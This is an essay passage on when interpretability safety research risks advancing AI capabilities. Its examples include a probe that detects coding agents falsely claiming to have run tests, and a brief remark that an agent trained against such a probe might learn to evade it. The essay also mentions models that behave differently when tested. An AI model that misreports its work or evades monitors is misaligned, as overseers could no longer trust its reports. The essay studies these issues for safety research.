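5. Who needs to see the result for it to do any good, and would it be a mistake to show it to everyone? If so, is the project worth starting?

A probe that catches coding agents when they claim to have run tests they never ran would address a clear safety problem. Google DeepMind suggests almost the same proxy task, catching models that lie about having faked tests, but warns that researchers must first find natural examples and establish that the examples are deceptive. It also notes that a detector that reacts only when a model states outright that it intends to lie would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss strategic deception. Asking the agent, or reading its chain of thought, might work as well as a probe.

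The probe seems to give a developer little direct help. It leaves the model unchanged. It also takes little computation, because it reuses activations the model has already produced, so Google DeepMind recommends probes in a companion piece as a first layer of monitoring for deception and sabotage.

The third question is harder to answer. Comparing the model's capabilities before and after would be uninformative, because the probe doesn't change the model. But a developer could use the probe as a reward to train an agent, as Goodfire did for made-up claims. The agent might then write better code, or it might only learn to evade the probe. The researcher could find out only by training a model against the probe, which would mean doing much of the developer's work herself.

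The researcher could publish the method and some of the examples, and give the rest only to people who test monitors. The probe is a few lines of standard code, but the examples are more valuable, since Google DeepMind credits a carefully built dataset for some of the best probes for hallucination. On balance, the project seems safe enough to start.

Suppose another researcher notices that a model often ignores a safety instruction it received tens of thousands of tokens earlier. She wants to find out how its attention heads use the key-value cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. This project also has a clear safety aim and a good test, which is whether she can predict from the activations when the model is about to forget the instruction.

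But a map of the stored entries that attention heads use also shows which entries they ignore, and an engineer could delete those. The memory for long texts is one of the larger costs of running a model, so asking the second question makes the spillover risk clear. Asking Nanda's question would not, because the map adds understanding.

A researcher could estimate the spillover by deleting the cache entries that the model ignores and measuring how much memory this saves at the same accuracy. The test would itself give her a working compression method, much like *DuoAttention*. If she ran it on a small model and kept the result private, she would at least have an estimate of the spillover before deciding what to do.

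The narrower project would track only the safety instruction, measuring how much attention it gets as the conversation grows and raising an alarm when that attention drops. This would reveal little about the rest of the cache. It might also miss the real cause, for example if the heads still attend to the instruction but later layers don't use it.

It's also unclear how much harm the full map would do. Developers already have several ways to shrink the cache, so another might save them little more memory. But *DuoAttention* saved memory even in models that already used grouped-query attention. A cautious researcher would probably begin with the alarm, draw the full map only if the alarm fails, and show the map to a few people before posting it. Christopher Potts, by contrast, would probably advise her to draw the map and publish it.

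### The case against caution

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts wants the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models, and also to diversify away from AI safety. This is partly because he thinks such wins would help reduce scepticism and bring more of his smartest colleagues into the area. If he is right, a field that avoids improving models will stay smaller and make slower progress on safety as well. He admits that favouring methods with a clear path to better models could narrow the field's mission. To encourage his colleagues, he lists subjects that people once dismissed as irrelevant, beginning with theoretical physics, "until the atomic bomb", though that example may worry readers concerned about spillover.

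Others think some spillover is desirable because it reduces the "alignment tax", the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system behave as intended. A reader of *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* hoped for a negative tax, so that safer systems would improve faster than the rest and companies would adopt them out of self-interest. The same reader pointed out that a safety team that achieved this might end up leading the field in capabilities, with the responsibility that brings. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough on superposition might be better than getting the same capabilities through scale and trial and error, because the new models would also be easier to interpret. But they expected engineers to quickly modify the new design and make it harder to interpret again.

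Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the common argument that safety researchers have to advance capabilities to study the dangers of more capable systems. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build the systems. Later events partly support their view. Google DeepMind's team says people had theorised for years about models that behave differently in tests, but had seen little of this behaviour before 2025. By then it was a practical problem in a commercial model.

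The case against caution is stronger for newcomers. Nanda often saw newcomers without a mentor become very anxious about spillover, and he thought they should relax. An unmentored first project probably won't produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan agreed, and told anyone still worried to ask a more experienced researcher. Too much caution could lead people who might have become good safety researchers to give up or never publish.

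One commenter on their post made a numerical argument for publishing. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a result that helps both fields will help interpretability far more in proportion. Suppose there are 500 interpretability researchers and 50,000 capability researchers, and a result saves each field five years of one person's work. That is 1 percent of a year's labour for interpretability and 0.01 percent for capabilities. But if the result makes every researcher in both fields 1 percent more productive, both speed up equally. A better explanation of deception might save a fixed amount of work, while a widely used debugging tool would make every researcher more productive. The argument is therefore weakest for general-purpose tools, which also improve most through wide use.

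A researcher who drops a project loses all of its safety benefit, while one who narrows it or delays publication loses only part. In the best-known case, Anthropic's work on induction heads, even a delay would have done more harm than good. Keeping the work private would have deprived the designers of H3 and Hyena of a source of ideas, but no widely used model is known to depend on either architecture. It would also have deprived interpretability researchers of one of their most useful findings, which later helped others find retrieval heads.
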